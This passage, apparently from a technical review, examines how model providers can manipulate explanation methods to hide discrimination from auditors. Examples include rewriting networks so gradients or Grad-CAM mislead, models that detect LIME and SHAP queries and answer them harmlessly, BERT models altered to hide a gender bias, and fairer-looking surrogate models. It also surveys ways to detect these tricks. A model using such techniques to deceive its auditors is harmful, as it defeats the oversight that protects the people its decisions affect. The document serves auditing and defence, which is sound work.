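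Unscaled numbers are not safe either. If the application form also records whether an applicant is Mr or Ms, the bank could move the weight of 0.9 from gender to this title. Every real applicant would keep their score, and gender's attribution would be zero under all the methods in the table. The bank could even manage without a second feature. Since gender takes only the values −1 and 1, everything in between is off-data. Suppose that the network replaces gender in the score by

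ReLU(2 · gender + 1) − ReLU(2 · gender − 1) − 1

This expression is still 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, but it is flat around both values and rises only between them. The gradient with respect to gender is therefore zero for every applicant, although the decisions are as discriminatory as before. Integrated Gradients would still attribute 0.9 to gender if its baseline for gender were 0, because its path from 0 to 1 includes part of the rise.

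Real records limit the tax trick, because the noisier the relationship between two features, the less a provider can exploit it without changing real decisions. Anders and colleagues generated their applicants artificially, so tax is always exactly 40 per cent of income. If a bank rounded tax to the nearest hundredth on this scale, an error of 0.005 would shift the rewritten score by 5, which is more than the difference of 1.8 between a man and a woman. With a multiplier of 10 instead of 1,000, the same rounding would shift the score by just 0.05, but gender's share would fall only to 10 per cent.

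### Scores and probabilities

An auditor also has to ask which output stays the same, the class scores or the probabilities. A classifier normally computes one score for each class and then applies the *softmax*, which converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. As *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out, adding the same function to every score can therefore give the gradients of the scores any structure without changing the probabilities.

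Suppose the loan model has an "approve" score of 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income and a "refuse" score of 0. Adding 100 · income to both leaves the man's approval probability at 0.73. But if the bank explains the "approve" score with gradient times input, gender's share drops from 90 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Unlike the trick with tax, this one preserves the probabilities for every input, so no test of the probabilities alone could detect it.

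The guarantee for gradients under exact rewrites still holds here, because it covers the output that stayed the same, the probability, and the bank explained a different one. The distinction matters in practice because, as Anders and colleagues note, researchers and standard software usually compute explanations from the scores. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives an example with Grad-CAM and a photograph of a football. After such a change, the heatmap computed from the scores no longer located the ball, while the heatmap from the probabilities did not change.

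### Retrained image classifiers

Nobody can write down an equation for the surface on which real photographs lie, so researchers find rewritten image networks by training. They train a finished network further to preserve its predictions while bringing its explanations close to a target. The main experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and use networks that were standard at the time.

The image experiments of Anders and colleagues come closest to the theorem. They retrained classifiers for handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs until the heatmap for every image showed the number 42. On test images not used in retraining, the similarity between heatmap and target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. They report an accuracy change of about 0.2 percentage points, which fits the digits and clothing, but the loss on the colour photographs was 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the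 explanation method. A single retrained network gave misleading heatmaps for gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

Heo and colleagues worked on a larger scale, with three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used three methods to make a heatmap uninformative: moving it to the frame of the picture, suppressing the pixels that had been most important, or shifting its centre. In a harder task, they put pictures of elephants and fire engines side by side and retrained the networks to swap the two explanations, so that the heatmap for "elephant" would highlight the fire engine. The table gives the percentage of images on which each manipulation met a threshold they set, based on 10,000 images for the first three tasks and 200 for the swap.

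| Manipulation and method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the frame, Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Move to the frame, LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Suppress important pixels, Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| Suppress important pixels, LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Shift the centre, Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Shift the centre, LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |
| Swap, Grad-CAM (elephant, fire engine) | 1.0, 70.0 | 76.0, 87.5 | 4.0, 0.0 |
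| Swap, LRP (elephant, fire engine) | 94.5, 95.0 | 34.0, 31.5 | 0.0, 0.0 |

Destroying an explanation was much easier than replacing it with a specific false one, and on DenseNet121 the swap failed almost completely. Heo and colleagues suspect this was partly because of their threshold, since some of the DenseNet121 heatmaps had visibly changed. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. It fell from 76.1 to 74.2 per cent for ResNet50 with its Grad-CAM heatmaps moved to the frame, the case with the 97.3 per cent success rate.

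These networks are only approximately equivalent to the originals, and even an exact rewrite can change Grad-CAM and LRP, so the success rates do not isolate the effect of off-data directions. They are still useful for judging whether an auditor can detect manipulation by comparing methods. When Heo and colleagues retrained ResNet50 to move its Grad-CAM heatmaps to the frame, the manipulation carried over to LRP on only 0.8 per cent of images, so checking LRP as well would have exposed it. When they targeted LRP instead, the manipulation carried over to Grad-CAM on 42 per cent of images and to gradients taken at an internal layer on 81 per cent. Agreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that nobody has manipulated the network. Adding random noise to the weights did not reveal the manipulation either, because the original and manipulated networks lost accuracy at similar rates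 and the false heatmaps persisted.

### Hiding a feature in tables and text

A regulator will more often deal with tabular data than with photographs. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on four datasets of personal records, covering income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending. In each run they chose a sensitive feature, such as gender, race or age, and added a penalty whenever a small change in that feature affected the network's error. They then applied six explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and an approximation of Shapley values.

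The sensitive feature dropped in the ranking under all six explanation methods. In the income records, Integrated Gradients ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,510 people in the training data before retraining and about five afterward. With LIME, the number fell from 4,029 to 29. The effect also held for people whose records were not in the training data.

Retraining lowered accuracy on test data by 2 to 6 points and changed the prediction for 7 to 19 per cent of people. With so many changed predictions, a defender of the explanations could reply that the new network really does use gender less and that the explanations correctly reflect this. Dimanov and colleagues tested this idea by training other networks with the sensitive feature held constant. The manipulated networks were more accurate than these, which suggests that they were still using the feature.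 The output of some manipulated networks also changed substantially when the researchers varied the feature across its range and averaged over everything else. They conclude that retraining had mostly flattened the slope around each person's record, like the step function for gender in the loan model.

They also computed six measures of unfairness before and after the retraining. Some networks became fairer, some became less fair and some hardly changed, although the sensitive feature nearly vanished from the explanations in every case. An auditor could not have used the explanations to tell these outcomes apart.

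In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) first changed the explanations of a text model without retraining it. They merged BERT with a small second network whose outputs were nearly the same for every class, so that it rarely influenced a prediction, but whose gradients were very large for chosen words. The merged and original models made the same prediction in 99 per cent of cases when judging whether a text was positive or negative, and in 98 per cent when judging whether one sentence followed from another. In the first task, the gradient ranked the opening word as the most important in 8.3 per cent of texts for the original model and 99.5 per cent for the merged model.

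Wang and colleagues applied the same method to a network that had learned to use gender to guess from a biography whether someone was a surgeon or a physician. They had encouraged this by removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the training data. After the merger, the gradient ranked the opening word first in 97 per cent of biographies, up from 6 per cent, while accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The bias remained, but an auditor who looked at the top-ranked word would no longer have seen it.

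Integrated Gradients held up much better. The share of texts in which it ranked the opening word first rose only from 2.2 to 2.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues put this down to implementation invariance, since the two models were nearly equivalent. However, the axiom covers only networks that are exactly equivalent. When the researchers also retrained the original BERT to have small gradients, the share rose to 47.8 per cent for positive and negative texts, though only to 5.6 per cent for pairs of sentences. Together with the results on images, this suggests that Integrated Gradients resists manipulations designed for other methods better than those designed with it in mind.

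### Newer models

The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes this kind of retraining as one of the standard attacks on explanations. It defines the attack as one that does not reduce the model's predictive performance, which is the weakest of the three grades of equivalence. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still counts the vulnerability of post-hoc methods to deliberate manipulation among the most significant findings in its field, citing results from 2019 to 2023.

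Recent experiments on vision transformers, a type of image network, change the input and leave the weights alone. *eXIAA* (2025) compares a vision transformer with ResNet-18, an older design, on altered ImageNet photographs. The transformer's predictions changed less, but its explanations were no more stable. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) tested CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, by changing selected pixels to redirect the heatmaps that show which parts of an image fit a description. On ImageNet, the most highlighted regions before and after the change had an overlap of only 0.45 to 0.55, where 1 means identical regions, while no probability moved by more than 0.004. On Flickr30k, another photograph dataset, the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87, so those heatmaps mostly stayed in place.

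Given these two results, a newer network's more stable predictions are no longer a reason to expect more stable explanations. But neither result shows that someone could rewrite these models to give misleading explanations for an auditor's own, unaltered images. Babadi and Karimipour describe the robustness of explanations in vision-language models as largely unexplored.

### Whether the changed attribution is false

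Heo and colleagues call their manipulated heatmaps wrong and support this with an experiment. They retrained a DenseNet121 to suppress the pixels that Grad-CAM had originally ranked highest. They then disturbed the pixels of 10,000 images in order of importance and measured how quickly the performance of the original and retrained networks fell. When they followed the original heatmap, performance fell almost equally in both networks. When they followed the new heatmap, performance fell less in both than when they disturbed pixels in random order. The retrained network still relied on the old pixels, while its heatmap highlighted pixels that mattered less than a random selection.

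The loan model supports the opposite view. Its gradient for tax is −1000, which is correct because recording 0.41 instead of 0.4 would lower the score by 10. Before its final step, the rewritten score is a weighted sum, and gradient times input is exact for weighted sums, as Anders and colleagues themselves note. The exact contributions are therefore 0.9, 400.1 and −400. The explanation changed because the function changed, and a method that still reported the old weights would describe a different model.

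The two sides are judging different claims. A gradient is a rate of change, and in both loan models it is correct as one. A Grad-CAM heatmap usually comes with the claim that the network relies on the highlighted region, and the experiment by Heo and colleagues refutes that claim for their retrained network. The bank's argument fails because it treats a claim about the rate of change as a claim about what the model relies on. The bank concludes that gender is not a reason for the decisions because it has a tiny share of the gradient, but in both models a woman scores 1.8 points less than a man with the same income and tax.

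Showing that a feature is not a reason for a model's decisions also doesn't show that the model is fair. Dimanov and colleagues describe a model that ignores age entirely, so an attribution of zero to age is correct. In their small example, two older people and one young person deserve a favourable decision, but the model grants it only to the older two because it relies on another feature that happens to separate them from the young person.

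The data don't show that the new loan attribution is false or that the old one was true. The weights (0.9, 0, 0.25) also give every real applicant the same score as the original model does, because a quarter of tax is a tenth of income. Real applicants' scores therefore can't determine whether to attribute the effect to income or to tax. They do determine the gap of 1.8 between men and women, and the rise of 0.1 for each unit of income together with the tax due on it. The rewritten model gives the same rise, since 400.1 − 0.4 · 1000 is 0.1.

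Bordt and colleagues would therefore count only the part of an explanation that lies along the data. They argue that a direction across the data leads to unnatural images and that people would struggle to make sense of it. Anders and colleagues use the same idea as a defence, projecting explanations onto the realistic directions. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) applies a similar standard to measures for grading explanations. It considers three models that rely on the same protected feature for all realistic inputs, two of which are designed to behave differently elsewhere and mislead an explanation method. A good measure, by this standard, should give a high grade to the same explanation for all three. Bordt and colleagues also caution that lying along the data is necessary for a meaningful explanation but not sufficient, because many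 realistic changes to an image have nothing to do with the decision.

This position works as long as the data stay as they are. Suppose the government cuts the tax rate from 40 to 30 per cent. Under the original weights the scores don't change, since tax has a weight of zero. Under the rewritten weights, the man with an income of 1 now scores 101 instead of 1, and a woman with the same income scores 99.2. The bank would start approving almost everyone. An explanation restricted to last year's realistic directions would not have shown this risk, but the raw gradient would have, because its value for tax is −1000. Gender would then hardly affect who gets a loan, as its tiny share of the rewritten model's attribution had suggested.

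## Judging explanations made by querying the model

An auditor who cannot see a model's weights can still send it inputs and record its outputs. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations need only this access, so a rewrite that preserves the output for every possible input cannot change them. However, most of the inputs these methods send are artificial, and two models that give the same outputs for all real applicants can give different outputs for artificial ones. Their explanations can therefore differ.

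### Where the artificial inputs come from

LIME creates variants of a record by adding random noise to its features. Suppose again that everyone pays 40 per cent of income in tax, and the auditor asks about an applicant with an income of 3 and tax of 1.2. LIME might query the model about an income of 3.4 and tax of 0.9, a combination that no real applicant has. SHAP, which fills in missing features from reference data, might combine this applicant's income of 3 with the tax of 0.4 paid by someone who earns 1.

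A *counterfactual explanation* tells a refused applicant what would have to be different for the bank to approve the loan. A common way to find one is to search for a record x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the approval probability and d is the distance from the applicant's actual record x. The first term favours records that the model would approve, the second favours records close to x, and λ sets the balance between them.

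This search can also end at an off-data input. The earlier pair of models, one using income and the other tax divided by 0.4, agree on every real applicant. If both approve scores of 5 or more, both refuse an applicant who earns 4 and pays 1.6 in tax. The closest record that the income model approves has an income of 5 and tax of 1.6. The closest that the tax model approves has an income of 4 and tax of 2, so the bank would advise the applicant to pay more tax.

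### One piece of information in two columns

For Shapley values, the effect of off-data inputs depends on how the method fills in missing features. The earlier application form records both gender (x₁ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman) and title (x₂ is 1 for Mr and 0 for Ms). The two always match, and half the applicants are men. One model scores applicants by gender, f = x₁, and another by title, g = x₂. A man's input is (1, 1), and both models give him a score of 1. The average score is 0.5, so his attributions must add up to the difference, 0.5.

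*Independent* Shapley values fill in the missing features from a randomly chosen applicant, while *conditional* Shapley values use applicants who match the known features, which preserves the correlation between features.

| Known features | f, independent | g, independent | f or g, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gender only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Title only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
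| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to gender, title** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0, 0.5)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

With independent values, adding gender raises the score of f by 0.5 whether it is added before or after title, so gender gets all the credit. With conditional values, whichever feature is added first raises the score by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 on average.

The independent values differ between the models because their calculation includes the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), a woman called Mr and a man called Ms. These are the only inputs on which f and g disagree. A bank that replaced f with g would reduce gender's independent value from 0.5 to 0 without changing any decision. The conditional values would stay the same, but title's conditional value is 0.25 even in f, which does not use title.

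### Which Shapley values are right

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue against conditional values because they can give credit to a feature that the model f ignores, and so fail to describe the model. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. Gender and title go together in real life, but anyone can enter "woman" and "Mr", and the program will return a score. To find out what an input does, one should set it to a chosen value and leave the others as they usually are, as independent values do. This requires no knowledge of why gender and title are related.

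They support the argument with experiments on weighted sums, taking a feature's true contribution to be its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Independent Shapley values came closer to this standard than conditional ones. But for a weighted sum, the independent Shapley value is exactly that product, so the experiments cannot show which definition an auditor should prefer.

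Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend conditional values, which use the model's outputs only on realistic inputs and so must be the same for any two models that agree on those inputs. They trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data. After retraining, the independent value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional values remained similar.

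Their other objection is that training does not control a network's answers to unrealistic inputs, so an explanation based on those answers may be meaningless even for an honest model. They tested this with artificial data in which 1 per cent of records were outliers, because 5 of their 20 features broke a pattern that all the other records followed. A model identified every outlier. An explanation counted as wrong if those 5 features did not receive the 5 largest values. A quarter of the independent explanations were wrong when the data contained very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional values were wrong far less often.

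Independent values show whether the model uses a column, and conditional values show how closely its output follows the information in that column. The conditional value is more revealing when a bank has moved its discrimination from gender to title. But if a bank scores applicants only by income and men earn more on average, gender will usually have a nonzero conditional value too. An auditor who took this as proof that the model reads the gender column would wrongly accuse the bank.

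Conditional values also depend on which columns the bank includes. If the form recorded gender in ten columns, each would receive 0.05 instead of 0.25, even though the decisions would be the same. In this example the auditor can avoid this by treating all columns that record gender as a single feature, which then receives 0.5 in both models under either definition. That is harder when a column only partly reveals gender, as occupation might.

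Conditional values also require knowledge of how the features vary together. Except for simple datasets, this has to be estimated, and Frye and colleagues trained additional networks to do so. Errors in those networks affect the explanation, and a provider who trains them has another setting to choose. Sarpong and Commey note that independent and conditional values agree only when the features are independent of one another, and they consider the question of which method is correct usually ill-posed. *cc-Shapley* (2026) continues the dispute, arguing that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

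### Models that treat queries differently

The retrained census network shows that a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its data can hide a feature. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested how far a provider could exploit this. A model can discriminate on realistic inputs while giving harmless answers to the artificial inputs that an explanation method sends.

The experiments used three datasets: records of criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), statistics on American communities and their crime rates, and German loan applications. Each experiment began with a model that based every decision on a single sensitive feature. The table shows how often a harmless feature replaced the sensitive one at the top of the explanation in records set aside for testing. The last column shows how often the model designed to mislead SHAP made the same decision as the original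 model.

| Dataset | Hidden feature | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same decisions (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime, 1,994 communities | White share of population | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit, 1,000 applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models designed to mislead LIME made the same decision as the original on every test record. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and a made-up feature unrelated to race received 0.42. The evidence against SHAP is weaker, because the models designed to mislead it changed between 9 and 25 per cent of decisions. In the changed cases, the decision no longer followed the sensitive feature, so part of the discrimination had actually been removed.

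SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless answers depended on two features instead of one. The sensitive feature was then moved out of first place in only 67 per cent of explanations for COMPAS and 71 per cent for the communities data. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the fact that Shapley values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread the credit over several features.

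Adjusting the settings would not have helped an auditor, because the manipulation worked equally well when the researchers changed the size of the neighbourhood LIME considers or the number of reference records SHAP uses. Switching methods was more useful, since models designed to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP. Models designed to mislead SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

The manipulation depends on how well the model separates artificial inputs from real ones, which Slack and colleagues measured with the F1 score, where 1 means no errors. LIME kept working until the score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results on COMPAS. They also tried to combine the strengths of the two methods by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combined explanation's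 accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

The combination is not yet a safe choice, because Chauhan and colleagues tested it only against models designed to mislead LIME alone or SHAP alone, and did not check how well it explains ordinary models. Multiplying the scores also has a drawback, because if either method gives a feature a score of zero, the combined score is also zero.

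### Detecting manipulated answers

A model that treats artificial queries differently from real records may give a query a different decision from the one it gives similar real people. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) tests for this. The auditor collects real records and obtains the model's decision on each. For every query that LIME or SHAP sends, the auditor finds the most similar real records. Let a be the typical distance to those with the same decision as the query, and b the typical distance to those with the opposite decision. The query's score is b/(a + b). If the model approves a query whose approved neighbours are at a distance of 3 and whose refused neighbours are at a distance of 1, the score is 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25. A low score is suspicious because the query resembles real people who received the opposite decision.

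Carmichael and Scheirer judge the whole model by comparing the scores of the queries with those of real records. The table shows the difference, and higher values are more suspicious. Where a manipulated model has two values, the first is for harmless answers that depended on one feature and the second for those that depended on two.

| Dataset | LIME, honest | LIME, manipulated | SHAP, honest | SHAP, manipulated |
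|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the honest models from the manipulated ones, but for LIME the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. More of LIME's queries are far from the real data, where even an honest model's outputs are hard to predict from its decisions about real people. An auditor who must fix a threshold in advance could therefore use the test with SHAP, but with LIME would risk accusing an honest model or missing a manipulated one.

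The auditor can also discard suspicious queries and generate new ones until enough remain for an explanation. On COMPAS, the agreement between LIME's ranking and the features the model used was 0.31 for the unmanipulated model. It fell to 0.23 and 0.10 for the two manipulated models, and returned to 0.30 and 0.31 after the auditor discarded the suspicious queries. The method needs only the model's final decisions, and on COMPAS it worked almost as well with a tenth of the reference data. But Carmichael and Scheirer tested it only against the manipulation by Slack and colleagues, so it is unknown how well it works against a provider who knows about the test.

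*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes another test, which looks for inconsistencies between imperfect sources of information about a model. On census records, it detected 80 per cent of manipulations that flipped decisions at random within the protected group, but only 57 per cent of those that shifted scores.

If an explanation method sends only realistic queries, the model cannot tell them apart from real applicants. Carmichael and Scheirer describe three methods that make queries more realistic. Neighborhood SHAP takes its reference data from people similar to the applicant, and CLIME restricts LIME's queries by rules. EMaP alters records in directions orthogonal to the data manifold, which better preserves the overall structure of the data. All three reduced the effect of the manipulation in earlier tests. But CLIME works only with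 discrete data, and experts have to write its rules by hand. Carmichael and Scheirer consider it unclear how the quality of Neighborhood SHAP's explanations compares with that of ordinary SHAP's.

### Counterfactual advice that depends on the starting point

Even with realistic queries, counterfactual explanations have a separate weakness: a small change in the applicant's record can lead to a very different explanation. Many methods start at that record and adjust it in small steps until no further step improves the result. The search may therefore stop at a counterfactual that is better than those close to it and miss a better one further away.

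Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained networks that exploit this on the data about communities and crime. A protected group of communities and the rest seemed to need similar changes to get the better prediction. But after one small, fixed alteration to the records of the unprotected group, the search found much easier changes for that group. With Wachter's algorithm, a widely used search method, the average required change was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the others, and the alteration reduced the latter to 1.8. For three other search methods, the alteration reduced the required change by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.5.

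These networks were within 1 per cent of ordinary ones in accuracy. An auditor who examined only the original records would have seen nearly equal treatment with three of the four methods. With the fourth, DiCE, the averages were 49.6 and 42.6, which might have raised questions. Repeating each search from random nearby points could still miss the hidden advantage, because the advantage depends on one particular alteration. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) leaves open whether a provider could succeed without knowing which search method the auditor will use, so keeping that choice secret is an easy precaution but an unproven one.

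### A simple substitute for the model

A provider can also leave the model untouched and explain it with a simple substitute, such as a short list of if-then rules that reproduces most of its decisions. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues searched for substitutes that look fairer than the model, measuring unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. For a model of census incomes with a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women, they found a rule list with a gap of 5.8 points that agreed with 91 per cent of the model's predictions. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues at least halved the unfairness on four datasets while keeping agreement above 81 per cent on COMPAS and above 90 per cent on the others. Agreement was similar for people whose records were not used to build the substitute, so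 high agreement does not rule out fairwashing. A smaller gap does not prove fairwashing either, as Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues show in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022). If an honest substitute approves 90 per cent of the people whom the model approves and 10 per cent of those whom it refuses, in both groups alike, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. They therefore compare the substitute's errors between the groups, because fairwashing has to make different errors in each to close the gap. For a COMPAS model with a gap of 21.4 points, a provider who knew about the test could still present a substitute with no gap if the auditor tolerated a difference in errors of up to 0.2 on their scale, but could not get the gap below 10.7 points if the limit was 0.1.

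## Judging claims about neurons, features and circuits

A provider can describe the parts of a network instead of scoring input features. The bank might report that a particular neuron detects gender and that its engineers have disconnected it, or that a circuit of six units makes the decision. These claims describe how the network computes its scores. An exact rewrite changes the computation but not the scores, so it can make a true claim about a neuron false. When DeepLIFT gave two equivalent networks different attributions, that counted against DeepLIFT, because an attribution should measure what an input contributes to the output. But if a neuron's description changes after a rewrite, the new description may be correct.

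### Two standards for explaining the interior

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, argues that an internal measurement can be read as a property of the function only if it is the same for every network that computes exactly that function. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, applies similar reasoning to circuits. Many sets of weights can produce the behaviour that training rewards, so a circuit found in one network may be an accident of its training run.

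Others want explanations to reflect the implementation. As He and colleagues point out, an audit may be looking for a hidden mechanism behind harmless behaviour, and then how the network computes is what matters. *Mechanistic?* (2024) defines mechanistic interpretability, in its narrow sense, as the search for causal mechanisms in a network's internal representations, which excludes tests that use only inputs and outputs. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, their interactions and their organisation, and so shows where someone could intervene. An engineer who wanted to change the allowance in the two credit-score networks f and g would need to know which unit subtracts it, which an explanation identical for both networks could not show.

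Both standards fail when taken to the extreme. A complete record of every multiplication describes the implementation perfectly, but *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that such a record exists for every network and is seldom concise or illuminating. An explanation that had to remain true after every exact rewrite could describe only the function, not how the network computes it.

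The dispute is therefore largely about which rewrites only relabel the network's parts. Few people would say that swapping two units, along with their weights, creates a new mechanism. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) proposes that a system implements a computation if the computation matches the system's causal structure after some translation, and acknowledges that whether they match depends on which translations one allows.

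An auditor can start from the wording of the claim. "Gender has no effect on decisions" is about the function the network computes, so it must hold for every network that computes exactly the same function. "This neuron detects gender" is about one network, so the auditor has to test it on the weights the bank submitted.

### Rotating the activations of a transformer

In a transformer, each layer reads from one main activation vector, often called the residual stream, and adds its result back to that vector. In many models the vector first goes through *RMS normalisation*, which divides it by its length, up to a constant factor, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale weight. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that the main vector of such a network can be rotated without changing any output.

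The scale weights stretch some coordinates more than others, which would interfere with a rotation, so Ashkboos and colleagues first multiply them into the input weights of the next layer. The normalisation then only divides by the vector's length, which a rotation does not change. Next, they rotate everything that writes to the main vector, namely the embedding that turns words into vectors and the output weights and biases of each layer. Finally, they apply the reverse rotation wherever the network reads from the vector, in the input weights of each layer and in the last step that produces the scores.

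A vector with two coordinates shows how a rotation affects the meaning of a neuron. Suppose the first coordinate is 3 for a male applicant and −3 for a female applicant, and the second is income, which is 4 for both. A unit in the next layer reads only the first coordinate. The rotation replaces (a, b) with (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b).

| Step | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | (3, 4) | (−3, 4) |
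| Divided by its length, 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Next unit, weights (1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Rotated vector | (5, 0) | (1.4, 4.8) |
| Divided by its length, 5 | (1, 0) | (0.28, 0.96) |
| Next unit, weights (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The next unit receives the same value in both networks, so everything after it stays the same. In the original network, the first coordinate is a gender neuron and the second does not depend on gender. In the rotated network, each coordinate depends on both gender and income.

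After the rotation, the information about gender is still present, along the direction (0.6, −0.8). Setting the first coordinate of the original vector to zero leaves (0, 4) for both applicants. Subtracting from the rotated vector its component along (0.6, −0.8) leaves (3.2, 2.4) for both, which is the rotated form of (0, 4). In either network, the next unit then returns 0 for both the man and the woman.

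Engineers sometimes rotate a network to compress it. Ashkboos and colleagues used rotation to concentrate the important information in a few coordinates so that they could delete the rest. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same kind of rotation to run language models with 4-bit numbers. An honest provider may therefore use a rotated copy of a model, and a list of neurons compiled from the original weights would be wrong for that copy.

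Some models use *layer normalisation* instead, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation no longer preserves the model's outputs. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction into the preceding weights, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMS normalisation.

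A network can also be rewritten inside its layers. An attention head decides which words to use by multiplying "queries" by "keys", so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves the output unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that this shrinks the gradients for the query weights and enlarges those for the key weights, so a ranking of heads by gradient size may change. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a standard head permits any invertible change of its internal coordinates. Many current models encode word positions by rotating queries and keys, which permits fewer changes. In both cases the product of the query and key weights stays the same, and *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses this product to describe heads in a way that doesn't depend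 on the coordinates.

The hidden neurons between a layer's input and output weights cannot be rewritten as freely as the main vector without changing the network's outputs. Each neuron passes through its own nonlinear operation, such as a ReLU, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation there. A claim about one of these neurons therefore has a firmer basis than a claim about a coordinate of the main vector, although permuting, rescaling and duplicating neurons can still affect it.

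### Which claims a rotation leaves true

| Claim about the original network | After a rotation of the main vector |
|---|---|
| The first coordinate carries gender | False |
| One direction carries gender, and removing it makes the two applicants' results equal | True for the rotated direction |
| The directions for gender and income are perpendicular | True |
| Replacing the whole output of a certain attention head changes the answer | True |
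| A certain hidden neuron inside a layer responds to gender | True |

The same holds for a subspace, a set of directions taken together. Its coordinates change, but its dimension and the effect of removing it do not. To compare directions between two copies of a network, an auditor has to rotate them along with the weights. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for steering vectors, which people add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If a rewrite multiplies the activations by a matrix A, it must also multiply the steering vector by A.

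The last two claims in the table can fail under other exact rewrites. For example, if an attention head is split into two identical copies, each with half the output weight, replacing the output of one copy has only half the direct effect of replacing the original head's output. The split can falsify a claim about how many parts write to a direction, but it doesn't affect causal claims about the whole direction.

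Karasan measured how much such choices can affect a practical decision, using a score for whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Computing the score requires deciding how many directions in the model's activations are important. A common statistical method for this compares the data with a copy in which each coordinate is shuffled separately. Rotating the activations does not change how much they vary along their main directions, but it changes the result of the shuffling.

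In a version of the experiment that isolated this effect, the number of selected directions changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. Across five language models and three subject areas, rotations changed the full pipeline's decision for a median of 26 per cent of texts. Repeating the shuffling with different random numbers, without a rotation, changed none of 1,200 decisions. Scores that do not depend on the choice of coordinates stayed the same and distinguished the two kinds of text about equally well, so an auditor who needs an internal measurement can ask for one of these scores without obvious loss.

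Rescaling is a concern as well as rotation. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes a rewrite of the language model Qwen3.5-9B that doubles the main vector from layer 20 onward. The outputs changed only by rounding errors, but one measure of layer 19's influence on the end of the network doubled. The rewrite requires adding a multiplication to the architecture, so an auditor could notice it from the model's structure.

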